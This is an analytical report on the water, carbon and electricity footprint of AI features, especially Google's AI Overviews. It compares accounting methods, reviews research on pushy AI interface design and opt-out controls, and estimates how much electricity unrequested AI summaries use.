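Elsworth and colleagues report that the median Gemini prompt consumes 0.26 millilitres of water and causes 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. This unit counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. The water figure covers only cooling at the data centre. Both figures are based on company-wide averages for 2024, so they do not vary with where a prompt runs. Vahdat and Dean note that no independent party had verified them.

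For the 2025 Verge article *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, Calma interviewed two researchers whose earlier estimates Google had cited. Both objected that Google had left out the water used by power stations, and both objected to how it counted carbon. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, accused Google of "hiding the critical information", and De Vries-Gao said the water figure showed only a small part of the whole.

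Google's general rule was to count energy use under its "operational control", meaning energy use it could change. According to VU Amsterdam's *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025), Google said in a note on the study that it left out indirect water because it does not fully control water consumption at power plants. De Vries-Gao replies that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main international standard for corporate emissions reporting, requires companies to report the emissions from electricity they buy, even though they don't run the power plants. This is persuasive because Google's carbon figure includes power plants' emissions, but its water figure leaves out the water they consume. Indirect water is harder to estimate, but Google could have published it separately as a range.

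Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, objects that the critics never said how much water was missing. A rough estimate is possible using De Vries-Gao's later paper. He estimates that electricity for Google's US data centres consumes 2.97 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, assuming that every site has the same water usage effectiveness (WUE). At that rate, 0.24 Wh adds about 0.7 millilitres, for a total of nearly 1 millilitre, or about 20 drops.

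That is still far below the older estimate of 10 to 50 millilitres per response in *Making AI Less 'Thirsty'* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Ren, a co-author, called Google's comparison with it misleading because only the older estimate includes water used by power stations. Adding that water to Google's figure narrows the gap by a factor of almost four, but the older estimate is still at least ten times higher. More efficient models and Google's use of a median could explain much of the remaining difference, since the older estimate used averages and was for GPT-3, a model from 2020.

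### Two ways to count carbon

The market-based method assigns a company the emissions of the electricity it has contracted to buy, so purchases of clean energy lower the figure. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid where the company consumes the electricity, whatever it has bought. Google published only the market-based result for Gemini, though its paper also gives the factor needed for the other calculation:

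- **Market-based:** 0.24 Wh at 94 grams per kilowatt-hour is 0.023 grams. Adding 0.010 grams, mainly for making the hardware, gives the published 0.03.
- **Location-based:** 0.24 Wh at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour is 0.083 grams. With the same 0.010 grams for hardware, the total is about 0.09.

The choice of method therefore changes the result almost threefold, and the gap has since grown. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on the 2025 figures for Alphabet, Google's parent company, lists location-based electricity emissions 5.4 times as high as market-based ones. Joshi (2026), in *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, puts electricity use that year at 43 terawatt-hours. This implies roughly 65 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour with credit for clean-energy purchases and 350 without it. The grids Google used were thus about as carbon-intensive as in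 2024, and almost all the improvement came from those purchases.

The credit also varies by region. In the figures that Ernst & Young reviewed, purchases removed 93% of Alphabet's electricity emissions in North America but only 16% in Asia and the Pacific. An AI summary produced in Asia could have a much larger market-based footprint than Google's global average.

The case for market-based accounting is that contracts can help finance new wind and solar farms. Google says it signed agreements for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy in 2025. Guidi and Dominici point out that location-based figures will also fall as such projects start supplying the grid. But Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* argues that current rules on "green" electricity do little to speed up decarbonisation. The rules can also let two customers claim the same clean power.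 Outside Europe, Alphabet lacks the comprehensive data needed to adjust the grid average for electricity that other companies have already claimed.

When an AI feature adds to electricity demand, the location-based figure is the better guide to emissions on the current grid. But it is still an average, and the power station that raises its output to meet the extra demand may be cleaner or dirtier than average.

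### Mistral's life-cycle assessment

The French company Mistral AI has published figures with a much wider boundary. A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's impacts from raw materials onwards, and Mistral commissioned one from Carbone 4, a consultancy, with support from ADEME, the French ecological transition agency. Two other consultancies reviewed it. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives these figures for a 400-token answer from Le Chat, its assistant:

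- 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent
- 45 millilitres of water
- 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent, a measure of resource depletion that weights each material by its scarcity relative to the metal antimony

The figures cover manufacturing and location-based electricity emissions, but exclude the user's device and training. Mistral reports that training had emitted 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and used 281 million litres of water as of January 2025.

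Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's published one. Using location-based accounting for Google's figure cuts the ratio to about 12. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from model size. Mistral assessed Large 2, one of its biggest models, and found that impacts rise roughly in proportion to size. The answers may also differ in length, since Google gives no length for its median prompt.

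The water gap is harder to explain. Mistral's 45 millilitres is more than 170 times Google's published figure and about 45 times the rough total that includes water used at power stations. Mistral's figures work out to 39 litres of water per kilogram of carbon dioxide equivalent for an answer, compared with 14 litres for training. Its announcement doesn't include energy use per answer or a breakdown of the water use, so outsiders cannot tell whether the difference comes from manufacturing, the power supply or the method. Mistral calls the study a first approximation.

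### Chips, buildings and unused capacity

Making AI hardware causes emissions before it is used. Factories use electricity and process gases to make chips, and data centres need large amounts of steel and concrete. To assign a share of these emissions to a single response, analysts divide a machine's manufacturing emissions by the work it does over its lifetime. Elsworth and colleagues do this for accelerators, processors and memory, but not for buildings. Their estimate of 0.010 grams per Gemini prompt is about 30% of the market-based total and 11% of the location-based total.

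Manufacturing data are much weaker than electricity data. Mistral says no reliable inventory of the impacts of making a GPU exists yet, so its assessment approximated those impacts. TechSpot reports that in that assessment, training and inference caused 85.5% of the model's emissions and 91% of its water consumption, leaving 14.5% and 9% for everything else.

Hardware and construction make up a larger share of emissions in company accounts. Alphabet's emissions from capital goods, mainly servers, network equipment and buildings, were 9.0 million tonnes in 2025, including a small amount from the use of devices it sold. That is more than three times its market-based electricity emissions and about 60% of its location-based electricity emissions. *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, from theheartoftech, puts data-centre construction at roughly 2.3 million tonnes.

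The share is larger than in the Gemini figure partly because, under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a company counts the whole footprint of a server or building in the year it acquires it. A company that is expanding quickly therefore reports emissions for machines it has barely used. The 9.0 million tonnes also include equipment unrelated to AI. Alphabet estimated most of the total from models and spending, and only about 7% was based on data from suppliers.

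Dividing a server's manufacturing emissions by its lifetime use makes the result depend on demand. Suppose that making a server causes 3 tonnes of emissions and the company expects it to handle 300 million responses. Each response then accounts for 0.01 grams, close to Google's figure. If people use the feature only a tenth as much as expected, the same 3 tonnes come to 0.1 grams per response, more than the location-based emissions from its electricity.

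A company that switches on a feature for a billion people has to install enough machines for the busiest hour it expects. If many of those people later turn the feature off, the company saves electricity, but the emissions from making the machines have already occurred, and the spare machines still draw some power while idle. The company can limit this waste by giving the machines other work, as Google does when it moves models around to follow demand. It may then need fewer new servers, so lower use of one feature can reduce manufacturing emissions later.

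## How AI features run without a user's request

A built-in AI feature uses energy for inference only when its model runs. What starts the model therefore matters more for the footprint than how much of the screen the feature takes up. Four kinds of trigger cover most built-in features:

| What starts the model | Examples | If the user ignores the feature |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary action, such as a search | AI Overviews; AI comments on a recorded workout | The model still runs each time |
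| A background event, such as an incoming message or a pause in typing | Notification summaries; code completions | The model still runs, sometimes for output that nobody sees |
| A click on a button or pop-up | A "summarise" button in a document | The model doesn't run |
| A message that the user types into a chat | An assistant in a messaging app | The model doesn't run |

A search summary uses energy whether or not anyone reads it, and background features can waste even more. A code completion tool typically sends the surrounding code to a model when the programmer pauses, to have a suggestion ready. If the programmer starts typing again before the suggestion appears, the tool may discard it, so the model can run far more often than the programmer notices.

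An AI button uses almost no energy until someone clicks it. The imaginary feature in the earlier footprint example ran ten times a day for each of a billion people and used 3.4 gigawatt-hours a day. Suppose the company replaced the automatic output with a button that appeared just as often, and people clicked it 1% of the time. The feature would then use 34 megawatt-hours a day, or 1% as much.

Users sometimes open AI features by accident. Beignon and colleagues found that pressing the space bar in Notion can open its AI assistant, whereas other commands need a slash. But opening an assistant does not necessarily run a model, so many of these accidents probably use no inference energy until the user enters a prompt.

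### Features that run on the user's device

Some features run on a phone or laptop instead of in a data centre. When Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, launched, users had to turn it on before the iPhone downloaded the models it needed (Singh, 2026, *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI*). Once a model is on the phone, each run uses energy from the battery.

Suppose a phone summarises 100 notifications a day, each summary is 30 tokens long, and the phone uses 1 joule per token, including the energy for reading the messages:

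**100 × 30 × 1 joule = 3,000 joules ≈ 0.8 Wh**

A phone battery holds roughly 15 Wh, so the summaries would use 5 to 6% of a full charge. Over a year they would use about 0.3 kWh, which costs the user a few cents. The 1 joule figure is an assumption, and a larger model or longer messages could raise it considerably.

Moving the work to the phone avoids the data centre's cooling water and building overhead. It also gives up the energy savings from batching requests, although the small models that fit on a phone need much less energy per token. Carbon emissions then depend on the grid where the user charges the phone.

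### What *Imposing AI* found

In early 2024, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet noticed AI icons appearing in software they already used. That September, they began systematically collecting screenshots and descriptions of each AI-related change they came across. They also asked colleagues, friends and family for examples and posted open calls on the social network Mastodon. They included only features that were labelled as AI and belonged to products that had previously worked without generative AI.

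The three researchers grouped examples that used the same tactics, tagged each tactic with a label such as "takes up space" or "unremovable", and then checked the tags against the whole collection. They identified two broad strategies. One puts AI features ahead of a product's existing functions. The other presents AI as magic, with sparkle icons and purple gradients, or as a devoted assistant, with names such as "Copilot" and "Companion". Beignon and colleagues argue that both portrayals hide the computing behind the feature. Qwant, a French search engine, called its AI answer a "flash" response even though it appeared well after the ordinary results.

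They then compared the tactics with a 2024 classification by Colin Gray and colleagues of deceptive design patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate or restrict users' choices. Many of them matched:

| Pattern | Example in *Imposing AI* |
|---|---|
| Visual prominence: a distracting element competes with what the user came to do | AI features fill nearly a third of a Notion toolbar |
| Nagging: repeated prompts interrupt the user | Photoshop opens with a pop-up about generative AI, then a tooltip for the same feature |
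| False hierarchy: one option gets a better position than its equals | Snapchat keeps its AI assistant above every other conversation |
| Adding steps: a familiar task takes more effort | Qwant's AI answer pushes the web results further down the page |
| Bad defaults: the starting settings work against the user's interests | Strava, an exercise app, adds AI comments to activities with no option to turn them off |

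The "AI Summary" field that Notion adds to new databases is another bad default. Users can delete other fields with a "delete property" command, but the AI field's menu offers only "ignore property". Other apps let people decline AI only with phrases such as "maybe later", which imply that they will eventually accept it.

Beignon and colleagues concede that these patterns "are not deceptive per se", since users generally know that they are looking at an AI feature. They do not claim that designers intend harm, and they acknowledge that some may want to make AI accessible to more people. They criticize companies for using their control over the interface to create demand. The collection probably overrepresents the most intrusive designs, because people are more likely to notice and submit features that get in their way.

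Beignon and colleagues documented interfaces but did not measure energy or how much people used AI. Many of their 90 examples are buttons, banners and unopened chats, which use almost no inference energy by themselves and add to the footprint only if they persuade people to use AI more. Strava's comments and Qwant's answers do use inference energy, because the model runs without a user's request. Ranking the examples by environmental impact could therefore give quite a different order from ranking them by how intrusive they are.

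### Whether off switches save energy

An off switch saves inference energy only if it acts before the model runs. A control that removes the answer after it reaches the page saves none, because the data centre has already generated it.

Google Search has no setting that turns off AI Overviews. Google lets people turn off "AI in Search" in its Labs section, but that switch covers experimental features. It has also introduced an opt-out for website owners, which Southern (2026), in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*, described as it was rolling out. That control concerns websites' content, so Google can presumably still write a summary from other sites. People who search have to use workarounds:

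- **The Web filter**, which shows only links, comes too late to prevent a summary when the user selects it after a search.
- **Adding "-ai" to a search** removes the AI Overview, according to Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*. The user has to type it every time. Google's servers receive the instruction with the query, so they could skip the summary, but Google has not confirmed that they do. A hyphen before a word normally excludes pages containing that word, so the trick works badly for searches about AI.
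- **Making the Web filter the browser's default** takes a one-time change in Chrome's settings, which adds "udm=14" to the address of each search. The browser then never requests the ordinary results page, so this method probably does prevent the summary.
- **A browser extension** can remove summaries automatically. 9to5Google describes one called "Bye Bye, Google AI" that works by cutting out page code. This suggests that it hides a summary that Google has already generated or started to generate.

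The browser default looks like the best of these options for saving energy, but Corbett found that it removed news stories, fact boxes and the calculator in the search bar along with the AI summaries. People who want those features have to accept the summaries or keep switching between the two kinds of results.

Microsoft offers more direct controls for its search engine, Bing. *Microsoft finally realizes not everyone wants Copilot AI in Bing Search* (Okemwa, 2026) reported in June that Jordi Ribas, the company's search lead, had revealed an extension for disabling AI answers and acknowledged that "not everyone wants AI for everything". According to Windows Central's *Microsoft admits people don't want AI in search*, published in November, the extension works in Chrome and Edge and keeps AI off until the user turns it back on. It also makes Bing the browser's default search engine. Users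 who don't want to install it can add "-ai" to each search.

Microsoft describes both the "-ai" instruction and the extension as turning off Bing's AI features, which suggests that its servers don't generate AI answers when either is used. The servers receive the "-ai" instruction before they produce an answer, but the extension could hide answers after they arrive, so its effect on energy use is less certain.

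The Bing controls do not affect Microsoft's Office programs, which have had their own "Enable Copilot" checkbox since 2025. Clearing it turns Copilot off for every document in that program on that computer, but the user has to repeat this in each program. With Copilot off, the program does not need to send text to a model, so clearing the checkbox should prevent generation rather than just hide it. This saves little energy if Copilot would only have run when clicked, and more if it would have summarised each document unprompted. Some subscribers can also move to a cheaper plan without Copilot.

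Beignon and colleagues found no way to remove the AI assistant from the top of Snapchat's conversation list. Removing it would save almost no energy, because the assistant runs no inference until someone sends it a message. Being able to hide a chat feature like this is enough for people who find it annoying, and anyone worried about energy can leave it unused.

### The dispute over AI in school searches

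In August 2026, Google said it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many pupils who used Google Classroom, its software for managing lessons and homework. The next month, New York and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced one-year bans on pupils' use of generative AI. Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026) report in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's covers pupils of all ages on school devices.

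Google announced new controls on 3 November in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026). It would turn off Search, Gemini and two related products for school pupils' accounts until administrators "explicitly turn them on", as quoted in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026). The company said it had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers. According to *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (CNA, 2026), it planned to start in the United States and extend the controls worldwide, but had not set a date.

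The controls did not offer Search without AI. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told the New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" and that pupils at schools that banned AI would lose access to Search. Tangermann reports that Senator Bernie Sanders accused Google of "extortion", while Google said it was giving schools "more choice, not less". Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off the AI features and keep Search.

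Merod (2026) reports in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* that at a Los Angeles school board committee meeting on 13 November, board member Kelly Gonez called Google's announcement a "very cynical effort" to hold districts hostage. By the following Monday, AI Overviews had disappeared from searches on pupils' school devices, and the district confirmed that it had suspended them temporarily. It had already disabled AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, at the start of the school year.

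The district did not explain how it removed the summaries. TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) concludes that the district probably used a third-party filter, since Google offers no setting to remove them. Fairfax County in Virginia has developed plug-ins that strip summaries from the results. TechSpot notes that these plug-ins depend on how Google structures its pages, which suggests that they edit a page after Google sends it. If so, Google's computers still generate the summaries, and the schools avoid seeing them without reducing their environmental footprint. A filter that sent each search straight to the Web results could also save the energy used to generate them.

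The schools' objections concerned learning, safety and control, not electricity, but the dispute tested Google's claim that AI and search are inseparable. The claim is reasonable if "AI" includes the Transformer models that help rank results, because removing those would mean rebuilding the search engine. It is much weaker for generated summaries, since Google's own Web filter returns results without them and Bing lets users turn them off. In CNA's *I don't want AI in my online search* (2026), an academic also says that disabling AI answers is technically possible. Google's refusal to offer a full results page without summaries therefore looks like a product decision rather than a technical limit.

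### The case for leaving AI on

In defending AI Overviews, Google has described them as one of its most popular search features and reported that people who use them search more. It also says it tested the feature extensively before launch. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews* reports that Google gives this testing as part of its answer to people who ask why they cannot disable the feature.

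Turning a feature on by default helps people who would benefit from it but would never look for it, such as those who don't know that a search engine can summarise several sources. But the number of people who see the summaries is poor evidence that people want them, because everyone who uses the search engine sees them and nobody can opt out. Rising use could mean that people find the summaries helpful, or that they need more searches to check them. What people do with the summaries is better evidence of whether they value them.

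Google also planned to pilot "guided learning" in selected American schools from November 2026. The feature is meant to take pupils through a problem step by step instead of giving them the answer. If a pupil pastes in a physics question, for example, Search will respond with prompts to think through the concepts. This responds to teachers' worries about shortcuts, but it might increase energy use per homework question, since a guided exchange probably takes more responses than the single one needed for a summary.

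An education technology critic quoted in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) said Google was trying to "force people to use AI" for business reasons and saw no educational justification. Google could have other motives as well, but its motives don't determine whether the summaries are worth the energy they use.

Competitors have made the choice of whether to use AI a selling point. Singh notes that Google Search suggested DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine that lets people keep its AI features off, to a user who wanted an AI-free experience. Some AI functions in the Firefox browser are opt-in, and the note-taking app Obsidian offers AI only through optional plug-ins. In a poll attached to Singh's article, 64% of respondents wanted fewer AI features, 26% wanted better controls, and 2% wanted more AI features. Only 104 readers of a technology site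 voted, so the poll is weak evidence of what the wider public wants.

Los Angeles could use this competition as leverage. Jack Kelanic, the school district's chief information officer, said the district could change the default search engine "literally overnight". Individuals can also change theirs. Google's other school products, such as Classroom and Docs, are much harder for a district to replace.

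### Making AI off by default

An off-by-default rule would mainly lower the number of users, the first term of the footprint formula, because people who never turned the feature on would no longer add to its inference energy.

Experiments in other fields suggest that defaults could have a large effect. In a randomised trial with German households, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2015, Felix Ebeling and Sebastian Lotz varied the default on an electricity supplier's website. Of the customers who bought a contract, about 7% chose a slightly more expensive green tariff when they had to opt in, compared with 69% when it was already selected.

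Defaults may affect people's use of AI summaries less than their choice of electricity contract. A household rarely thinks about its tariff after signing up, whereas people who wanted search summaries would notice they were missing at their next search. A visible button would also make the feature easier to find than a setting buried in a menu. The German result therefore suggests that many people would leave AI off, but it can't be used to predict a precise percentage.

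The energy saving would probably be smaller than the fall in the number of users. In the imaginary example with a billion people and 3.4 gigawatt-hours a day, suppose that 10% turned the feature on. If they were average users, consumption would fall to 0.34 gigawatt-hours. But the people who turn on a feature are likely to be the ones who use it most. If they ran it 30 times a day, compared with an average of ten for everyone before the change, the total would be:

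**100 million users × 30 runs × 0.34 Wh ≈ 1.0 gigawatt-hour a day**

That is still a reduction of 70%. It could be smaller if people who no longer got a summary asked a chatbot instead, especially if the chatbot gave longer answers. Energy per run might also rise a little, because a company with fewer requests may run smaller batches and leave more of its machines idle.

If users turn on summaries once and then get one with every suitable search, the model will keep running for searches where they don't need it. With a button beside the results, they would instead request each summary. This would reduce runs per user as well as the number of users, but each summary would require an extra click and a short wait.

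Opt-out tools miss most of the possible environmental savings because people tend to keep default settings. Microsoft's Bing extension, for example, turns off AI only for people who know about it and install it. Beignon and colleagues therefore argue that placing responsibility on users will not solve the problem. They want companies to ensure, with each update, that people can keep using a service without increasing their environmental footprint or getting a worse experience. They also suggest that European competition law, particularly the Digital Markets Act, could address designs that exploit people's dependence on large platforms.

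Google's plan for schools leaves AI off by default, but administrators who want Google Search have to turn on AI along with it. The number of schools that do so will combine demand for both, so it will be of little use for measuring demand for AI summaries.

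## How much electricity unrequested answers in web search add up to

AI Overviews probably reach more people than any other unrequested AI feature. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, put their audience at over 2.5 billion people a month. Google has not published their total electricity use, but three numbers are enough for a rough estimate:

**electricity = searches per year × share with an AI Overview × energy per Overview**

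Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year. If 20% to 50% of them produce a summary, that makes 1 to 2.5 trillion summaries. Using the 0.24 Wh of the median Gemini prompt as a stand-in for the unpublished figure gives:

- **Low share:** 1 trillion × 0.24 Wh = 0.24 TWh a year
- **High share:** 2.5 trillion × 0.24 Wh = 0.6 TWh a year

This is an average draw of 27 to 68 megawatts over the year. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, by Microsoft researchers, estimates that a 30-megawatt data centre running at 80% of capacity uses just under 0.6 gigawatt-hours a day. One to three data centres of that size could therefore produce all the summaries.

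### How many searches produce a summary

In a May 2025 post for advertisers, Google (2025) put the number of searches at more than 5 trillion a year. Google rarely publishes search counts. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* (2025) reports that Google gave a figure of 100 billion a month in 2012, or 1.2 trillion a year, and from 2016 said only "trillions", which meant at least 2 trillion. The article also mentions a figure of 5.9 trillion from Rand Fishkin, a search analyst, which would raise the estimate by 18%.

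The Daily Tribune (2026) still put the number of Google searches at about 5 trillion a year in March and reported that it was growing, partly because of Google's investments in AI. The current total is probably higher. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Pichai said in October that search queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years.

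The share of searches with a summary is harder to estimate. The most careful figure comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults who let software record their browsing in March 2025. Participants made 68,879 distinct Google searches. On 10 and 11 April, the researchers collected the result pages for those searches and found an AI Overview on about 18% of them. Some pages may have changed by then, so participants may have seen slightly more or fewer summaries.

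Estimates for 2026 are higher, but they disagree with each other:

| Source of the estimate | Period | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Pew's panel | March 2025 | 18% |
| SparkToro, a market research company | Early 2026 | More than 20% |
| Similarweb, a web traffic company | July 2026 | 43% |
| Semrush, a search marketing company | July 2026 | 48% |

The last two figures come from Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026), and SparkToro's figure comes from Shopifreaks' *Google zero-click searches climb to 68% in early 2026* (2026). The gap between SparkToro's and Similarweb's figures is surprising because SparkToro's study used Similarweb's own records of the pages people visited (Search Engine Land, 2026).

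Different ways of counting could explain part of it. Suppose 99 people search for "youtube" and get no summary, while one person types a long question and gets one. Summaries then appear for 1% of searches but half of the distinct queries. Chapekis and colleagues found that longer queries and questions were more likely to produce a summary, so a count that gives every distinct query equal weight would probably overstate the share of searches that produce one, which is the figure the electricity estimate needs.

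Google may also have extended the feature quickly during 2026. Similarweb's figure started at about 15%, close to Pew's result, so the increase may be real even if 43% is too high. The low end of the 20% to 50% range fits the evidence better for 2025, but the share in late 2026 could be anywhere in that range.

These figures count only the summaries that appear on the page. If Google also generates summaries that it doesn't show, the estimate leaves out the electricity used to generate them.

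### How much depends on the energy per summary

The number of summaries varies by a factor of 2.5 across the range. Plausible and once-popular values for the energy of each one vary by a factor of more than 40:

| Energy per summary | What the figure describes | Total at 20% of searches | Total at 50% of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 Wh | A small model reading 5,000 tokens | 0.07 TWh | 0.18 TWh |
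| 0.24 Wh | Google's median Gemini prompt | 0.24 TWh | 0.6 TWh |
| 0.7 Wh | Average query to a large open model, with spare capacity | 0.7 TWh | 1.8 TWh |
| 3 Wh | The outdated estimate for ChatGPT | 3 TWh | 7.5 TWh |

AI Overviews use as much electricity as 22,000 to 56,000 American homes if each answer takes 0.24 Wh, or as much as several hundred thousand homes if each takes 3 Wh.

Google has an incentive to use a small, fast model for summaries. Pichai said 27 years of work on Search had taught the company that "latency matters". A smaller model could also save electricity. In the Microsoft researchers' simulation, a typical query used a median of 0.06 Wh on Mixtral 8x22B and 0.09 Wh on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compared with 0.31 Wh for models with more than 200 billion parameters.

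The simulation used an input of only 500 tokens, though, and the Microsoft researchers acknowledge that their method handles long prompts poorly. They say reading the input could add substantially to the total in tasks that retrieve documents or summarise several of them.

Caching could reduce this electricity use. Google could reuse the processed text of a popular web page, or store whole summaries. If half of all Overviews were stored copies, the model would run half as often and the total would fall by almost half. But stored summaries work best for queries that many people type in exactly the same words, and the long questions that tend to produce Overviews are less likely to repeat. Summaries of news or prices also go out of date quickly.

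Google's hardware has improved since the 0.24 Wh measurement in May 2025. Pichai announced a chip designed for inference, the TPU 8i, with up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation. Google could use that gain to produce the same summaries with less electricity or to make them more elaborate. At the same event, Pichai said Search would build interactive visuals and custom layouts for individual questions, for free. If Google adds these to ordinary results by default, the energy per answer could rise even as the chips improve.

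### Google's total electricity, water and emissions

Google's electricity use rose from about 31 TWh to about 43 TWh in 2025. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026) gives the 2025 total as 43.6 TWh. Data centres used over 97% of the total and accounted for almost all of the increase. Their consumption grew by 11.8 TWh to about 42 TWh, more than double the 2022 figure according to S&P Global (2026).

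In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google's chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), describes the 37% rise in electricity demand as the largest in the company's history. Data centre electricity use had grown by 17% and then 27% in the two previous years, according to *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, a paper by five Google executives (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026).

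The estimate for AI Overviews is small beside any of Google's totals:

| | Google in 2025 | AI Overviews at 0.24 Wh each |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 43.6 TWh | 0.24 to 0.6 TWh |
| Water consumed on site | 41 billion litres | 0.26 to 0.65 billion litres |
| Electricity emissions, location-based | 15.1 million tonnes | 0.08 to 0.21 million tonnes |
| Electricity emissions, market-based | 2.8 million tonnes | 0.02 to 0.04 million tonnes |

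The water and emissions totals come from figures that Ernst & Young reviewed. The estimates in the Overviews column use Google's published 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt and its average emissions per kilowatt-hour. By these estimates, Overviews account for roughly 1% of each total.

If each summary used 3 Wh, they would account for 7 to 17% of Google's electricity. They would also equal between a quarter and two-thirds of the increase from 2024 to 2025, compared with 2 to 5% of it at 0.24 Wh each. These shares of the increase are upper limits because Google introduced AI Overviews in 2024, so that year's total already included some of their electricity.

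Google's water consumption rose by 34% in 2025 and its greenhouse gas emissions by 18%. The rise in emissions was the largest Google had ever reported for a year, and most of it came from making hardware such as chips and servers, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Emissions from Google's own operations fell by 2% after credit for clean energy purchases, while supply-chain emissions rose by 25%.

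The supply chain's footprint depends on what is counted. Ernst & Young's review lists 15.9 million tonnes, whereas New Project Media reports 11.6 million. The lower figure appears to follow Google's method for its climate targets, which excludes some supply-chain emissions and gives credit for purchases that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol doesn't yet recognise.

Brandt also reports that nine Google products helped other people and organisations avoid an estimated 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, about three times Google's own emissions under that boundary. The nine include Nest thermostats, fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps and tools for planning solar power, but not AI Overviews. These savings don't justify unrequested summaries, because Google could stop generating them and still keep all nine products.

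### Why the increase can't be pinned on unrequested features

Google does not report its electricity use by product. Vahdat and colleagues attribute the growth in electricity use in 2024 to "all our products and digital services", including AI. That covers several large, fast-growing kinds of work unrelated to search summaries.

Some of the electricity serves other companies, which rent computing power from Google Cloud. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while search revenue grew by 12%, according to Xinhua. These figures suggest that paying business customers account for much of the recent expansion, although revenue is an imperfect guide to electricity use and the figures cover a later period than the environmental report.

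Google also trains its own models, and Pichai says it can now spread one training run across more than a million chips. By May 2026, people had generated more than 50 billion images with its Nano Banana models. The ordinary growth of services such as YouTube and Gmail also adds to electricity use. If Google's data centre electricity use had grown by 17% in 2025, as it did in 2023, it would still have risen by about 5 TWh, although AI contributed to the 2023 growth too.

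Joshi, the analyst who publicised the rise from 31 to 43 TWh, called it "a WILD testament to the obscene bloat and waste of GenAI" (PC Gamer, *'A wild testament to the obscene bloat and waste of GenAI'*, 2026). The figures support his claim that Google's electricity consumption has started to grow much faster, but they can't show how much of the growth came from generative AI, let alone how much of that was waste.

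### What Google's token count can show

Google publishes the number of tokens its models process. Pichai put the figure at 9.7 trillion a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3,200 trillion in May 2026.

The count sets a rough limit on how long the prompts behind AI Overviews could have been in spring 2025. If 18% of 5 trillion searches produced a summary, Google was showing 75 billion summaries a month:

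**480 trillion tokens ÷ 75 billion summaries = 6,400 tokens per summary**

Google also used its models for many other tasks, so the real average must have been lower. This makes it unlikely that a typical summary involved tens of thousands of tokens of web pages, which is another reason to doubt the 3 Wh figure. But the limit holds only if the count includes input tokens, the American share applies worldwide and Google generated a new summary each time. For May 2026, the same calculation gives a limit of 15,000 to 38,000 tokens per summary, which is too high to be of much use.

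Pichai gave figures for only some products, and none for Search. Google's programming interfaces, which outside developers use, processed about 19 billion tokens a minute, or around 820 trillion a month. That is a quarter of the total, if the total includes them. Google's own coding tools processed more than 3 trillion tokens a day, about 3% of the total on the same assumption.

Even a full breakdown of tokens by product would not show how much electricity each product uses. Writing a token with a large model takes far more energy than reading one with a small model, and reading a cached token takes even less. Token counts can therefore grow many times faster than electricity use. Between May 2024 and May 2025, Google's token count rose almost 50-fold, while energy for the median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33. If energy per token had fallen by the same factor across all of Google's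 products, the electricity used to process tokens would have risen by only about half.

### ChatGPT and the worldwide total

ChatGPT provides a useful comparison because its users ask for every answer. The Microsoft researchers cite a figure of 2.5 billion queries a day as of July 2025. At Altman's 0.34 Wh each:

**2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh × 365 days ≈ 0.31 TWh a year**

This is within the range for AI Overviews, but that range uses 0.24 Wh, a figure for a different Google product, whereas the 0.34 Wh figure is for ChatGPT itself. Comparing the number of answers is safer. ChatGPT's users sent roughly 0.9 trillion prompts a year at the 2025 rate, so Google may well show more unrequested summaries than ChatGPT gives requested answers.

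However, requested answers are more likely to be long, and long answers can account for most of the electricity used. The Microsoft researchers calculate that if one query in ten involved long reasoning, a billion queries would use 1.7 gigawatt-hours instead of 0.7. With that mix, 2.5 billion queries a day would use about 1.6 terawatt-hours a year. Search summaries have to appear quickly, so few can involve such long reasoning.

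AI Overviews and ChatGPT use little electricity compared with AI as a whole. Ostrovsky estimates that AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to New York state's peak demand. A constant 20 gigawatts would come to 175 TWh over a year. At 0.24 Wh per AI Overview and 0.34 Wh per ChatGPT response, the two services together would make up about 0.5% of that total.

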